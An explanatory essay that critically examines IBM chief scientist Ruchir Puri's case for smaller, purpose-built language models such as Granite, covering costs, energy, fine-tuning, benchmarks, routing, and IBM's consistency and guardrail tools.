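# Ruchir Puri's case for smaller, fit-for-purpose AI models

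## What does Ruchir Puri argue?

Ruchir Puri, the chief scientist of IBM Research, has argued since at least 2024 that companies do not need the largest general AI models for most of their work, and that smaller models built for a particular task serve them better. He is referring to language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which write text or computer code on request. IBM makes small language models under the name Granite and sells to businesses, so Puri is recommending what his employer sells. IBM "doesn't train big models", according to TIME's *How IBM CEO Arvind Krishna Is Thinking About AI and Quantum Computing*.

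Puri came to AI from chip design. According to AAEOY's *Ruchir Puri*, a biography for the 2014 Asian American Engineer of the Year award, IBM made him an IBM Fellow, its highest technical rank, for his work on how the company designs microprocessors. The IT History Society quotes him as calling the automation of more of that design work his "personal mission." He then led Watson, IBM's AI business, as chief technology officer and chief architect from 2016 to 2019, according to his official biography, IBM Research's *Ruchir Puri*. He was already discussing what companies want from AI in April 2017, in an interview titled TWIML AI's *Engineering the Future of AI with Ruchir Puri*.

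### Basic terms

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. Inference is running a trained model to produce an answer. Suppliers measure and price inference in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, such as those from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

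By convention, a small language model has up to a few tens of billions of parameters. It can run on one or a few processors. IBM's *Bigger isn't always better* counts models with tens of billions of parameters as small and those with hundreds of billions as large, and adds that small models learn from data on a specific domain. Some do, but many others are small general-purpose models, so size and specialisation are separate properties. IBM's writers and Puri often conflate them.

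A fit-for-purpose model, which IBM also calls "purpose-built", is one that a company has chosen or built to do a defined task at an acceptable quality and cost. It is usually small, but it doesn't have to be. Open-weight models can also be small or very large. Anyone the licence allows can download their parameters and run them.

Two common ways to give a model knowledge of a company's business are fine-tuning and retrieval. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples from the chosen task or domain. Retrieval looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives, leaving the model unchanged. A company with several models may also use routing, which sends each request to the cheapest model it expects to handle it well enough.

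### The statements and their dates

Two written interviews give Puri's argument in most detail. *AGI might have an efficiency problem*, by Rubio-Licht, is an edited question-and-answer piece from the newsletter The Deep View, apparently from late 2025, and is the best record of Puri's own words. *Foreign Press in Conversation with IBM Chief Scientist Dr. Ruchir Puri*, published in 2026 by Foreign Press USA, an association of foreign correspondents, summarises a video interview and quotes him in short phrases.

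Puri was already recommending smaller models in May 2024, when IBM released a family of Granite models for computer code with 3 billion to 34 billion parameters. He said the 8-billion-parameter version would have the right combination of weight, running cost and capability for many business uses, according to ITPro's *IBM just open sourced these generative AI coding models*.

In between, Puri appeared on five podcasts in the first half of 2025. The Deep View's *The state of AI with IBM's Chief Scientist* (2025) appeared on 25 February and Everyday AI's *The case for artificial useful intelligence (AUI) over AGI* (2025) on 13 March. Making Data Simple's *Still Essential* (2026) replays an episode from 23 April 2025, hosted by Al Martin, an IBM sales executive. The AI Forecast's *Artificial Useful Intelligence* (2025) followed on 4 June and AI-Curious' *Introducing "AUI"* (2025) on 12 June.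 The hosts wrote the published descriptions of these episodes, and they tend to put the case more sharply than Puri does in writing.

### The argument in steps

Puri does not lay out his case as a formal argument in either written interview. Put together from both, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI has value for a company only if it does the task well enough. Among the models that do, the cheapest is the best choice.
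2. Most of the tasks that companies want done are narrow.
3. Only a small share of them, "maybe five to 10%", need the deep reasoning of a frontier model.
4. Smaller, domain-specific models can do the others well enough, and for less money.
5. Companies should therefore give most of their AI work to such models.

Puri stated the rule about quality and cost in the interview with Foreign Press USA. He said that the key word is value, and compared an AI product that does not work to a car that does not drive, since nobody cares what either costs. Once the product works, he argued, cost becomes the deciding factor, because most companies cannot "consume cost like crazy". The host of AI-Curious had listed quality and cost together among the episode's topics about a year earlier.

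More formally, the rule is to pick the lowest-cost model among those whose quality on the task reaches some threshold. This advice is sensible and neutral about size. A large model would be the right choice if its price fell below that of a small one, or if the small one needed so much checking and maintenance that it cost more overall. Puri's preference for small models therefore depends on facts about prices and performance that are not part of the rule.

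The rule also treats any quality above the threshold as worthless, which is often wrong. In an invented example, a small model costs $1 per 1,000 requests and makes 30 mistakes, while a large one costs $20 and makes 20. If the company requires 95% accuracy, both models pass and the rule picks the small one because it is cheaper. But if each mistake costs the company $5 to fix, the small model costs $151 in total and the large one $120. The small model is cheaper overall only if a mistake costs less than $1.90 to fix.

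Puri's practical advice partly addresses this. He told Rubio-Licht that companies should choose the right task, define success through evaluations, and then improve the system step by step without expecting miracles at the first attempt. A company that sets the threshold by feel may well fall into the trap, which it would avoid by first working out what its mistakes cost.

### Useful intelligence and general intelligence

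Puri uses the term artificial useful intelligence (AUI) for AI judged by its value on real tasks. He contrasts it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. In the interview with Rubio-Licht, he describes usefulness as "solving a problem with the cost that I need", with the necessary efficiency and where the company needs it. He wants AI to help specialists and office workers get through a day's work, and says he is not looking to replace them.

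His best-known line on the subject is "I don't need artificial general intelligence to write an email." That is surely true, but companies today choose between frontier models and smaller ones, and both can write emails. An easy task is a reason to avoid the more capable model only if that model costs noticeably more, is slower, or has some other drawback. So even with the email example, Puri's case for smaller models depends on cost.

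Puri sounds milder about AGI as a goal in written interviews than in his hosts' descriptions. The description of The AI Forecast episode calls AGI "a distraction" from practical uses, and AI-Curious presents Puri as thinking it overrated. In the interviews, he calls AGI an exciting goal with deep implications and grants that work towards it improves the underlying technology. He gave Rubio-Licht the examples of reasoning techniques, new architectures and memory built into models, and said that purpose-built models "also benefit from continuous progress on this generalized technology", though they do not need "the whole bag of tricks".

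This concession limits the reach of Puri's argument. If small models inherit techniques that developers first worked out while pursuing general intelligence, then his advice is for the companies that buy AI, and it gives the laboratories that build frontier models no reason to stop. Puri also concedes that frontier models "do an amazing job", as he told Foreign Press USA, but he objects that most companies would be paying for ability they do not use.

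Puri seems to think AGI is some way off. Martin's notes to *Dr. Ruchir Puri on the Next Frontier*, the second half of their 2025 conversation on Making Data Simple, present AGI as the sum of IQ, EQ (emotional intelligence) and "RQ" (reasoning), with RQ as the missing piece. In 2026 Puri was still calling AGI "almost a theoretical question". The case for smaller models does not depend on AGI being far off, because even if it arrived next year, a company could still ask whether a cheaper model would do for sorting invoices.

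### Domain knowledge and company data

In the interview with Rubio-Licht, Puri says that companies need the right data and the right knowledge for the task, and that this is why IBM favours open ecosystems and "small-to-medium-sized models that can be purpose-built". Many people who recommend small models also claim that one tuned on a company's own data can match a much larger general model. Puri comes close to this claim but does not make it, and he does not mention fine-tuning on company records.

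His colleagues at IBM do claim, in *The power of small*, that a small Granite model combined with enterprise data can rival larger models on specific tasks at a fraction of the cost. They also mention customers who tuned Granite on their own material.

Retrieval works with a frontier model as well as with a small one, since a company can put the same contract or manual into either model's prompt. The need for domain knowledge therefore does not by itself favour small models. A stronger argument would be that fine-tuning closes most of the gap in ability and that small models are much cheaper to fine-tune and run. That would have to be tested on particular tasks, and Puri offers no such test in these interviews.

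### The estimate of 5–10%

Puri's argument depends heavily on the figure in the third step. If half of company tasks needed a frontier model, a business might reasonably buy one for everything and avoid running two systems. Puri gave the estimate to Foreign Press USA without citing a survey, a count of IBM's customers or a benchmark result to support it. He hedged it with "maybe", and in 2024 he had spoken only of "many" uses. It seems fair to treat the figure as the guess of someone who sees a lot of corporate AI projects, mostly from inside a company that sells small models.

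In his interview with Rubio-Licht, Puri also cited a different 5% figure, repeating a widely reported claim that only 5% of AI applications yield any value. That figure is about how many projects succeed, so it doesn't support a claim about how many need a frontier model, though readers could easily think it does.

Even if 5–10% is right, it is a share of use cases, which can differ greatly from the share of computing or spending. Suppose a company has 100 uses for AI and runs each of them once a day. In 95 of them, a model handles a short request of 1,000 tokens. The other five go to an agent, a model that works through many steps on its own, and each takes 75,000 tokens. That is the low end of the blogger Anand's range for office tasks that take a person about seven hours. The five agent tasks then use 375,000 of the day's 470,000 tokens, or 80%. At the high end of the range, 600,000 tokens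 each, they use 97%. Such a company could follow Puri's advice completely and still spend most of its AI budget on frontier models.

The mix of tasks in the example is invented, and many companies run simple tasks thousands of times a day, which shifts the result in favour of smaller models. Puri's argument best fits a business like a call centre that sorts a million messages a month. But a company can't work out how much it could save from the estimate alone.

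The share may also change. Companies choose their projects partly by what available models can do, so a count of present uses would leave out work that nobody has yet tried to give to a model.

### The brain and the GPU

Puri's favourite illustration of the energy demands of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the human brain. He told Rubio-Licht that the brain runs on 20 watts "and sandwiches", whereas one board of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips draws 1,200 watts. These chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that run most large AI models. He said AGI would need tens if not hundreds of these boards, and estimated that the brain is about 1,000 times more efficient.

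One board draws 60 times the brain's power, so a factor of 1,000, or 20,000 watts, corresponds to about 17 boards. With 100 boards, the factor would be 6,000. In the Foreign Press USA summary, the requirement has grown to thousands of GPUs, which would mean a factor of at least 60,000. Puri does not explain the change. None of these numbers is a measurement, since nobody knows what hardware an AGI would need.

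A more serious difficulty is that watts measure power, not energy. The energy a task uses is power multiplied by time. Suppose a person thinks for ten minutes about how to answer a customer's letter. The brain uses 20 watts for a sixth of an hour, or 3.3 watt-hours (Wh). If a model on one board writes the answer in five seconds, the board uses 1,200 watts for 1/720 of an hour, or 1.7 Wh, about half as much. Suppliers also process many requests on a board at once. If 20 requests share those five seconds, each accounts for 0.08 Wh, a fortieth of what the brain used.

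Puri could fairly reply that a very large model needs more than one board. With 17 boards and the same 20 requests, each answer takes 1.4 Wh. NVIDIA says in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* that cooling and other losses can leave only about 60% of a data centre's grid electricity for useful AI work. Including those losses, each answer takes 2.4 Wh, which is still below the brain's 3.3 Wh. The times and the number of requests sharing the boards are assumptions, and some other choices would reverse the result. But no plausible choice would give the brain anything close to a 1,000-fold energy advantage per task.

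guynich (2025), in *Hazy Research*, describes running a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2 at home on an older NVIDIA card. The card drew 65 watts, and the software predicted that 1,000 prompts would take 80 minutes, which works out to 4.8 seconds and about 0.09 Wh per prompt for the card alone. This is weak evidence, since it is a single informal reading from an unfinished run, but it is almost the same as the 0.08 Wh for the imagined board with 20 requests. The board draws 18 times as much power as the card but shares it among those requests.

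Long tasks use far more energy. Anand estimates that a frontier model working as an agent spends 50–500 Wh on a task from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional assignments. A person needs about 6.7 hours for such a task, during which the brain uses about 135 Wh. The agent therefore uses between a third and nearly four times as much energy as the brain, but less than the whole human body. These are a blogger's rough estimates from public figures, and they span a tenfold range. They assume that the agent finishes in about four and a half minutes, which implies an average draw of roughly 700 to 6,700 watts. That is equivalent to between half a Blackwell board and six boards, far fewer than the hundreds Puri imagines for AGI.

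It is also unclear whether the comparison between a brain and a Blackwell board favours small models. A small model on the board runs on the same 1,200-watt hardware as a large one. Its advantages are that each token takes less arithmetic, so the board can serve more requests in the same time, and that the model may fit on one board or a laptop. The comparison does not measure these advantages. Better hardware and software can also produce similar savings for large models. NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, says that software improvements raised performance per watt by up to five times in one month on DeepSeek V4, a large open-weight model from China.

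A better test would compare two models on the same tasks and record both their accuracy and the energy they used. Stanford University's Hazy Research group took a step toward this in *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025), which defines intelligence per watt as accuracy on a task divided by power and applies the measure to models that run on a user's own machine. The group judged these local models capable and rapidly improving on single questions in chat and reasoning. This result supports Puri's position better than the example of the brain does, at least for short requests, but dividing by power rather than energy leaves out how long the answer takes.

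Electricity is a small item in a company's accounts. At an assumed price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the heaviest task in Anand's range uses less than eight cents' worth. The company pays either its supplier's price per token or the cost of buying and staffing its own machines, and electricity is only part of either bill.

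## Can small models do most company work for less money?

A small general-purpose model is usually weaker than a frontier model. Companies can close some of the gap through fine-tuning, retrieval or both.

### Fine-tuning and retrieval

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the leading cheap way to fine-tune. A language model keeps most of its parameters in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of those numbers. LoRA, which the AI company Thinking Machines explains in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, leaves the original matrix W alone and adds a correction built from two thin matrices, B and A:

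W′ = W + γBA

The constant γ sets the strength of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they hold 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of W, and training changes only these. A reduces the 4,096 values entering the layer to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. LoRA therefore works well only if the task needs a change simple enough to make through so few values.

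The trained matrices make a small file. In *When Smaller Models Win*, an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly, Rosenblat (2026) points out that a hosting service can load this file onto a base model it already runs for other customers, so a company can use a tuned model without renting its own processors. LoRA also works on very large open-weight models, but Rosenblat reports that many developers of proprietary models have stopped offering fine-tuning. A company that needs fine-tuning may therefore have to choose an open-weight model, and a small one is cheaper to tune and run.

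Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile depends on the task. For example, if a company sorts support messages into 40 categories, a frontier model might need 2,000 tokens of definitions and examples before each 200-token message. A small model fine-tuned on past messages has already learned the categories, so it could process the message alone, which is one-eleventh as much text.

Caching narrows that advantage because the supplier stores its processing of the repeated instructions and charges less to reuse it. Krishna (2026), who runs IBM, says in *IBM CEO* that every major AI supplier now gives this discount. He also says that AI agents read roughly 600 words for each word they write, so the price of reading matters a great deal for them.

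Retrieval is better for facts that change, such as the notice period in a contract, because the model reads the current clause each time. Retrieval also works with a frontier model, so a small model's only advantage for this work is price.

### What Granite's design saves

IBM released Granite 4.0 in October 2025 with an unusual design meant to save memory. Most language models are transformers, which keep a record of every earlier token in working memory and use it to produce the next one. That record grows with the text. State-space layers, such as Granite's Mamba-2 layers, instead keep a summary of fixed size. Soule and Bergmann report in *IBM Granite 4.0* that the design has nine Mamba-2 layers for every transformer layer. IBM kept some transformer layers because they are better at learning a task from examples in the prompt.

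According to an IBM article that includes an interview with Kate Soule, the hybrid models can cut memory use by 70 to 80%. Soule and Bergmann give a figure of over 70%, but only for the memory used for long inputs and many simultaneous sessions. The stored parameters take up as much room as before. The IBM article's example is a 3-billion-parameter model that handles a 128,000-token text in four gigabytes of memory. At the stated precision of 8 bits, each parameter takes one byte, so the parameters take up about three of the four gigabytes.

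The memory saving therefore depends on the workload. A hypothetical transformer with 32 GB of parameters might need another 21 GB of working memory for a 128,000-token document. If only one layer in ten keeps a record that grows with the document, the 21 GB falls to about 2.1 GB, ignoring the small fixed-size summaries in the other layers. Total memory then falls from 53 GB to 34 GB (36%) with one such document open, and from 242 GB to 53 GB (78%) with ten. For a short email, the saving is close to zero.

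Two of the hybrid models also use a "mixture of experts", which runs only part of the model for each token. The larger one has 32 billion parameters and uses 9 billion at a time. This reduces the computation, but all 32 billion still have to be in memory. ITPro's *There is no law of computer science* (2025) notes that the technique makes it harder to say what counts as small, since Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion at a time.

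IBM soon abandoned both features. Granite 4.1, released in April 2026, comes in sizes of 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters, and each model uses all its parameters for every token. IBM Research says in *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* that the 8-billion version consistently matches or beats the 32-billion hybrid and that its simpler design is more flexible for fine-tuning. The two models do a similar amount of arithmetic per token, but the newer one has a quarter as many parameters to store. However, it lacks the hybrid's saving on long documents. IBM attributes the improvement to better training, as Soule and Bergmann had done for most of Granite 4.0's gains in accuracy.

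Granite 4.2 followed on 25 August 2026 in the same three sizes. IBM's model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *granite 4.2 30b NVFP4* (2026), describes the largest version as a dense transformer, so the hybrid design has not returned. The main addition is "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Thinking is on by default, according to IBM's *Granite 4.2*, though users can shorten it or turn it off. The extra tokens reduce the savings from using a small model. If a small model costs a thirtieth as much per token as a large one but writes five times as many tokens, the job costs a sixth as much.

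The scores below come from IBM's *Granite*, except for SWE-bench Pro, which comes from the model card in Replicate's *granite 4.2 8b*. All are IBM's own results, in percent.

| Benchmark | Task | 3B | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 74.3 | 79.3 | 77.2 |
| BFCL v4 | Calling software tools | 52.4 | 50.3 | 61.4 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 78.3 | 86.7 | 89.2 |
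| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | – | 47.7 | 57.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Longer software tasks | – | 19.1 | 33.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Multi-step work at a command line | – | 20.6 | 29.2 |

Model size makes little difference to following instructions, where the 8-billion-parameter model beats the 30-billion one, but much more to long coding tasks. This fits Puri's view that simple tasks can go to small models and harder ones to large models. Soule also conceded in the interview with IBM that there will always be complex reasoning tasks "that need much bigger models".

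Other small models do far better than Granite on the hard tasks. Deus Experiments' *How do models lose weight without crying?* reports 74.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Deus Experiments is a little-known research site, and its test set-up may differ from IBM's. But *IBM releases Granite 4.2*, by the consultancy DataNorth AI, also puts Qwen ahead on the same coding benchmarks. A company that accepts Puri's argument might well choose another developer's small model over IBM's.

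### Comparisons with frontier models

IBM's cost figures are hard to check. In *The power of small*, IBM says that Granite cost 3 to 23 times less than large frontier models in early proofs of concept, but it doesn't identify the tasks or the frontier models. In the same sentence, IBM claims that Granite matches or beats competitors, but only those of similar size. A company choosing between Granite and a frontier model also needs to know how the two compare in quality.

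Ritika Gunnar, IBM's general manager for data and AI, gave a more specific example in 2025, in partner content published by The Information. Gunnar said a financial institution had replaced GPT-4 with a fine-tuned Granite model and got "6% improved accuracy at 2% of the cost". She did not name the institution or the task, or say whether the cost included tuning. OpenAI had also released cheaper models since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The result is still plausible, because a small model with good training examples can beat a large untuned one on a narrow task.

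An earlier comparison in finance, however, favored general models over a specialized one. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg built BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on 363 billion tokens of financial text and a similar amount of general text. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan, Zhu and colleagues (2023) compared its published scores with those of OpenAI's general models. On conversational questions about figures in financial reports, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out names in financial documents.

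So a large supply of domain text did not make up for weaker general reasoning. But Bloomberg trained its model from scratch, whereas a company today would tune a much stronger open-weight model. The case is therefore better evidence against training a domain model from scratch than against tuning an existing one with LoRA.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, by Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), argues for using small models in agents on the grounds that most of an agent's calls to a language model are repetitive and narrow, such as filling in a form for another program. The researchers estimated that small models could take over about 40%, 60% and 70% of the calls in three open-source agents. These figures are judgements, since the researchers did not swap the models and measure the results. The estimates leave 30–60% of calls with large models, well above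 the 5–10% of use cases that Puri leaves to them.

Rosenblat's examples of small models doing well in tests include a 4-billion-parameter model called LiteResearcher, which beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some search benchmarks, and another model of the same size, which beat OpenAI's GPT-5 series in a few negotiations, such as over a salary. These are real wins, but the tasks were narrow and the losing models were older than the current frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

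Rosenblat's main example is chess, which general chatbots play badly, often breaking the rules. He trained a 15-million-parameter language model on a Mac mini, and it correctly predicted a human player's next move 27% of the time. He did not run a frontier model on the same test, so the result doesn't show that the small model is better.

Princeton University produced a stronger chess result in October 2026 with Queen, a 4-billion-parameter model rated 2697, which is grandmaster level. However, Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that Queen contains a network from a chess engine and that its rating falls to 514 without it. The network alone is rated 2987. Queen's playing strength comes from the engine, and a company could also connect an engine to a frontier model.

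Speech recognition is a better example of what a specialised model can do. IBM's Granite Speech 5.0 Turbo has 470 million parameters and contains no language model. According to IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*, it transcribes audio about 12,600 times faster than real time on one GPU. At that rate, a call centre could transcribe a million minutes of recordings in about 80 minutes. The centre would still need to check accuracy on its own calls, but the task is fixed, the volume is large and people can easily mark the errors.

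The best evidence on everyday questions comes from Stanford's Hazy Research group. IBM Research's *The future of AI is in your hands* reports the group's finding that the best local models could accurately answer 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning queries. That is close to the share of work Puri would give to small models. But single-turn queries don't include the work of agents, and local models aren't necessarily small, since some laptops can now run models with nearly 200 billion parameters.

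Krishna directly compares an open-weight model with a leading proprietary one on a hard task. IBM had AI agents design hardware for correcting errors in quantum computers. The open-weight model produced a 52-fold speedup for $26, while the proprietary model produced a 204-fold speedup for $299. Krishna does not give the open-weight model's size, so it may not be small. The result also fits poorly with his May 2025 claim, reported by ITPro, that smaller models "are now more accurate than larger models".

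Krishna advises exploring early designs with the cheap model and finishing with the expensive proprietary one. For 200 candidates and one final run, that would cost $5,499, compared with $59,800 for running the proprietary model on all 200. The plan works if the designs that look best with the cheap model are also good starting points for the better one.

Some work is still beyond even the best models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Under Puri's rule of choosing the cheapest model that is good enough, no model would qualify for work like this.

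Epoch's results also suggest that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular job. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, but Astra averaged 65% on the real tasks, 17 points below Fable. If two frontier models with similar scores can differ that much, a small model's good score on a public test is weak evidence that it will handle a company's invoices, and the company has to test it on those invoices to find out.

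### The cost of routing

Routing lets a company use small models without giving up the frontier model. Suppose all requests are the same size. Let f be the share that goes straight to the frontier model, r the ratio of the frontier model's price to the small model's, and e the share of small-model answers that the frontier model has to redo. The cost, relative to using only the frontier model, is:

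f + (1 − f)(1/r + e)

With Puri's upper estimate of 10% for f and a price ratio of 30, the cost is 0.1 + 0.9/30 = 0.13, a saving of 87%. If the frontier model has to redo a fifth of the small model's answers, the cost rises to 0.31. Even if the small model were free, the cost would still be 0.28, so reducing the number of failed answers would save much more than making the small model cheaper.

The saving also depends on the size of the requests. Suppose the hard 10% of tasks use ten times as many tokens as the others, and the small model never fails. Using only the frontier model then costs 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 = 1.9 units, and routing costs 1 + 0.03 = 1.03 units, so the saving drops from 87% to 46%. If requests are equal in size but f rises from 30% to 60%, the ends of NVIDIA's range, the saving falls from 68% to 39%.

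The formula also assumes that the company notices every bad answer at no cost. Hendrik Strobelt, a researcher at IBM, argues in an interview published by IBM Research that small models are cheap enough for a company to "run validation calls and still save some money". He is right about token costs, since checking each small-model answer with a second call at the same price would raise the cost from 0.13 to only 0.16. But the check has to be good, and Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to have people audit a sample. Strobelt also admits that breaking a job into small checked steps takes "much more engineering".

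A company that runs its own small model also has fixed costs. If two rented GPUs cost $4,320 a month and part of an engineer's time costs another $4,000, the total is $8,320 a month. If the company sends 10% of requests straight to the frontier model and has it redo a fifth of the rest, it avoids 72% of its former frontier bill. It would then break even if that bill was about $11,600 a month. With a bill of $5,000 it would lose money, and with a bill of $100,000 it would save about $64,000 a month.

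Tuning adds a recurring expense. A LoRA file trained for one base model generally doesn't work on another, and IBM released three generations of Granite in under a year. A company can either stay on an old version or pay to tune and test again. Small companies can avoid much of the hosting cost by using a service that charges per token, but someone still has to collect examples and watch for mistakes.

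### IBM's coding tool, Bob

IBM itself relies on both small and frontier models for coding. Its coding tool, Bob, routes tasks among Anthropic's Claude, models from the French company Mistral, Granite and specialised fine-tuned models, according to Bain's *IBM Think 2026* (2026).

Bob's costs also suggest a larger role for frontier models than Puri estimates. IBM's Sundaresan says in the company's *Meet Bob, a productivity tool that helps developers scale for enterprise* that work costing a dollar with a frontier provider costs about 35 to 45 cents on Bob. If Bob used only two kinds of model, with a price ratio of 30 and no failed answers, it would be sending 33–43% of the work to the frontier model. The real mix is surely more complicated, and these are round numbers from the seller, so they are weak evidence. Coding is also harder than most office tasks. Still, a saving of 55–65% is well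 below the 87% in the simple calculation.

Puri has cited IBM's coding assistants as an example of useful AI, but he probably did not mean Bob. The notes to his June 2025 episode of AI-Curious mention coding assistants without naming Bob. Taft reports in *IBM launches Bob, an agentic development platform for enterprise AI governance* that Bob had only about 100 users that month. Puri more likely meant an older product, watsonx Code Assistant, which Gunnar said in 2025 automated about 6% of the code across IBM's products.

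IBM's headline result for Bob is a 45% productivity gain. Arab News' *IBM sets out AI business blueprint with quantum in sight* (2026) describes it as self-reported by more than 80,000 employees. Taft writes that Bob has over 80,000 users, but that 45% is the average among only those who answered a survey. Sundaresan had already given the same figure when Bob had about 10,000 users, so it may not reflect the larger group.

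People can misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and none of these accounts mentions a comparison with developers who worked without Bob. Even if the 45% figure is accurate, it describes Bob with Claude included, so it does not show how much Granite contributed. IBM could help settle the question by publishing the share of Bob's tasks that each model completes and how often a larger model has to redo the work.

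## Do smaller models give companies more control and reason for trust?

Puri and his IBM colleagues also argue that models like Granite give a company more control and are easier to trust. Their argument tends to combine a model's small size, its open weights, its use for a narrow purpose, and its maker's careful practices, such as vetting the training data or accepting legal liability. Each of these can occur without the others. The table shows which of them produces each claimed benefit, and whether other kinds of model can offer it too.

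| Benefit | Main source | Large open-weight model | Frontier supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running on company premises | Open weights | Yes, with more hardware | Sometimes |
| Fixing a version | Open weights | Yes | Until the supplier retires it |
| Inspecting training data | Maker's practices | Only if the maker allows it | Rarely |
| Legal indemnity | Maker's practices | From some sellers | Yes, by contract |
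| Setting guardrails | Separate software | Yes | Yes |

Small size makes the first of these benefits cheaper, though it doesn't produce any of them on its own. At 8 bits per parameter, the largest Granite 4.2 model takes up about 30 GB, which fits on one 80 GB GPU. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, needs at least nine such GPUs for its parameters alone. A hospital that has to keep patient records in the building could run either model, but Granite would be much easier to afford. Google also sells a version of its Gemini models that runs in a customer's own data centre, so even a frontier model doesn't always require sending data away.

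Indemnity comes from a contract. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* says IBM was among the first companies to protect customers of watsonx, its AI platform, against copyright claims over a model's output. An IBM speaker in Metacast's *The Power of Granite in Business* says the protection applies when IBM offers the models through its platform. A company that downloads Granite for free may not have this protection. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make similar promises to their business customers.

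A narrow purpose also makes a model easier to test. If a model only sorts messages into 40 categories, the company can check its accuracy in every category against past messages, which it cannot do for an assistant that answers any question. But the company could give a frontier model the same sorting job and test it the same way, so the advantage comes from limiting the task.

### Consistent answers

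In his interview with Foreign Press USA, Puri uses "trust" in three senses: a model should give the same answer when someone rewords a question, it should be able to identify the limits of its knowledge, and users should be able to set its guardrails.

Puri thinks companies need consistency most. A company could easily measure it by wording each of 200 questions in five ways and counting how often all five answers agree, though a model that always gave the same wrong answer would also pass. Puri gives no such result for Granite or any other model, so his interviews offer no evidence that small models are more consistent than large ones.

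IBM's main tool for consistency is Mellea, an open-source library for building software that uses language models. Its developers, Nathan Fulton and Hendrik Strobelt, told IBM Research that it follows a pattern of "instruct-validate-repair". The program gives the model an instruction with explicit requirements, such as a 100-word limit for an invitation. It then checks the result and asks the model to fix it if it doesn't meet a requirement. Ordinary code can do some of the checking. For a legal brief, Fulton says, a program can look up each citation and reject any case that doesn't exist.

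How much this helps depends on the checks. Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right and each retry is an independent attempt. If the checks catch every error, three attempts leave only 0.1% of tasks unsolved, and the company knows which ones. If the checks miss a fifth of the errors, then out of 100 first answers, 90 are right and pass, 2 are wrong and pass, and 8 are retried. After enough retries, about 2.2% of the accepted answers are wrong, and the company can't tell which ones they are. Real results would probably be worse, since a model often repeats its mistakes.

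Mellea also doesn't guarantee that two answers agree. "The notice period is 30 days" and "The notice period is 60 days" both meet a requirement to answer in one sentence, and only a check against the contract would find the error. Fulton and Strobelt give no measurements of how much Mellea improves consistency. Developers can use the same pattern with large models too.

Puri made a related point about agents in February 2025, in his podcast conversation with Krietzberg, then editor-in-chief of The Deep View. He warned that errors multiply when an agent works in a loop, and gave the example of 0.94 raised to the power n. An agent that gets each step right 94% of the time completes ten steps without an error only 54% of the time. If checks raised per-step accuracy to 99.5%, it would complete all ten correctly 95% of the time. Puri therefore expects agents to succeed first in fields with reliable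 checks, such as software, where programmers have for decades had automatic tools for finding errors. His argument is persuasive, but it supports starting with checkable tasks, whatever the size of the model.

### Knowing what it doesn't know

A well-calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A company could accept the confident answers and send the doubtful ones to a person or a frontier model. Puri counts "uncertainty calibration" among IBM's breakthroughs but gives no figures for it. IBM Research describes small add-ons to Granite, including one that estimates how accurate an answer is from the documents the model retrieved. It gives no error rate for that add-on.

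Besides being calibrated, a model's confidence has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. This requirement is especially important for small models, because they store fewer facts and tend to give more false answers when they have no documents to draw on.

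### Guardrails

Puri wants users to set their own limits because, as he says, "what is responsible in one use case is irresponsible in another." For example, a pharmacy's AI assistant may have to discuss overdoses, while a toy shop's has no reason to.

IBM's tool for this is Granite Guardian, a family of small models that screen prompts and other models' answers for risks. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes the first versions, which had 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. They check for bias, violence and other harmful content, and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules.

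Guardian also checks whether retrieved documents support the answers based on them. In one of the researchers' examples, a document says that Andy Warhol's film *Eat* was first shown on 16 July 1964 and the film-maker Jonas Mekas was born on 24 December 1922. An answer that gives Mekas's date of birth as the date of the screening is "ungrounded", and Guardian should flag it.

Padhi and colleagues reported that Guardian scored 0.871 for detecting harmful content and 0.854 for detecting errors in retrieval. Each score is the probability that Guardian rates a randomly chosen bad example as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5.

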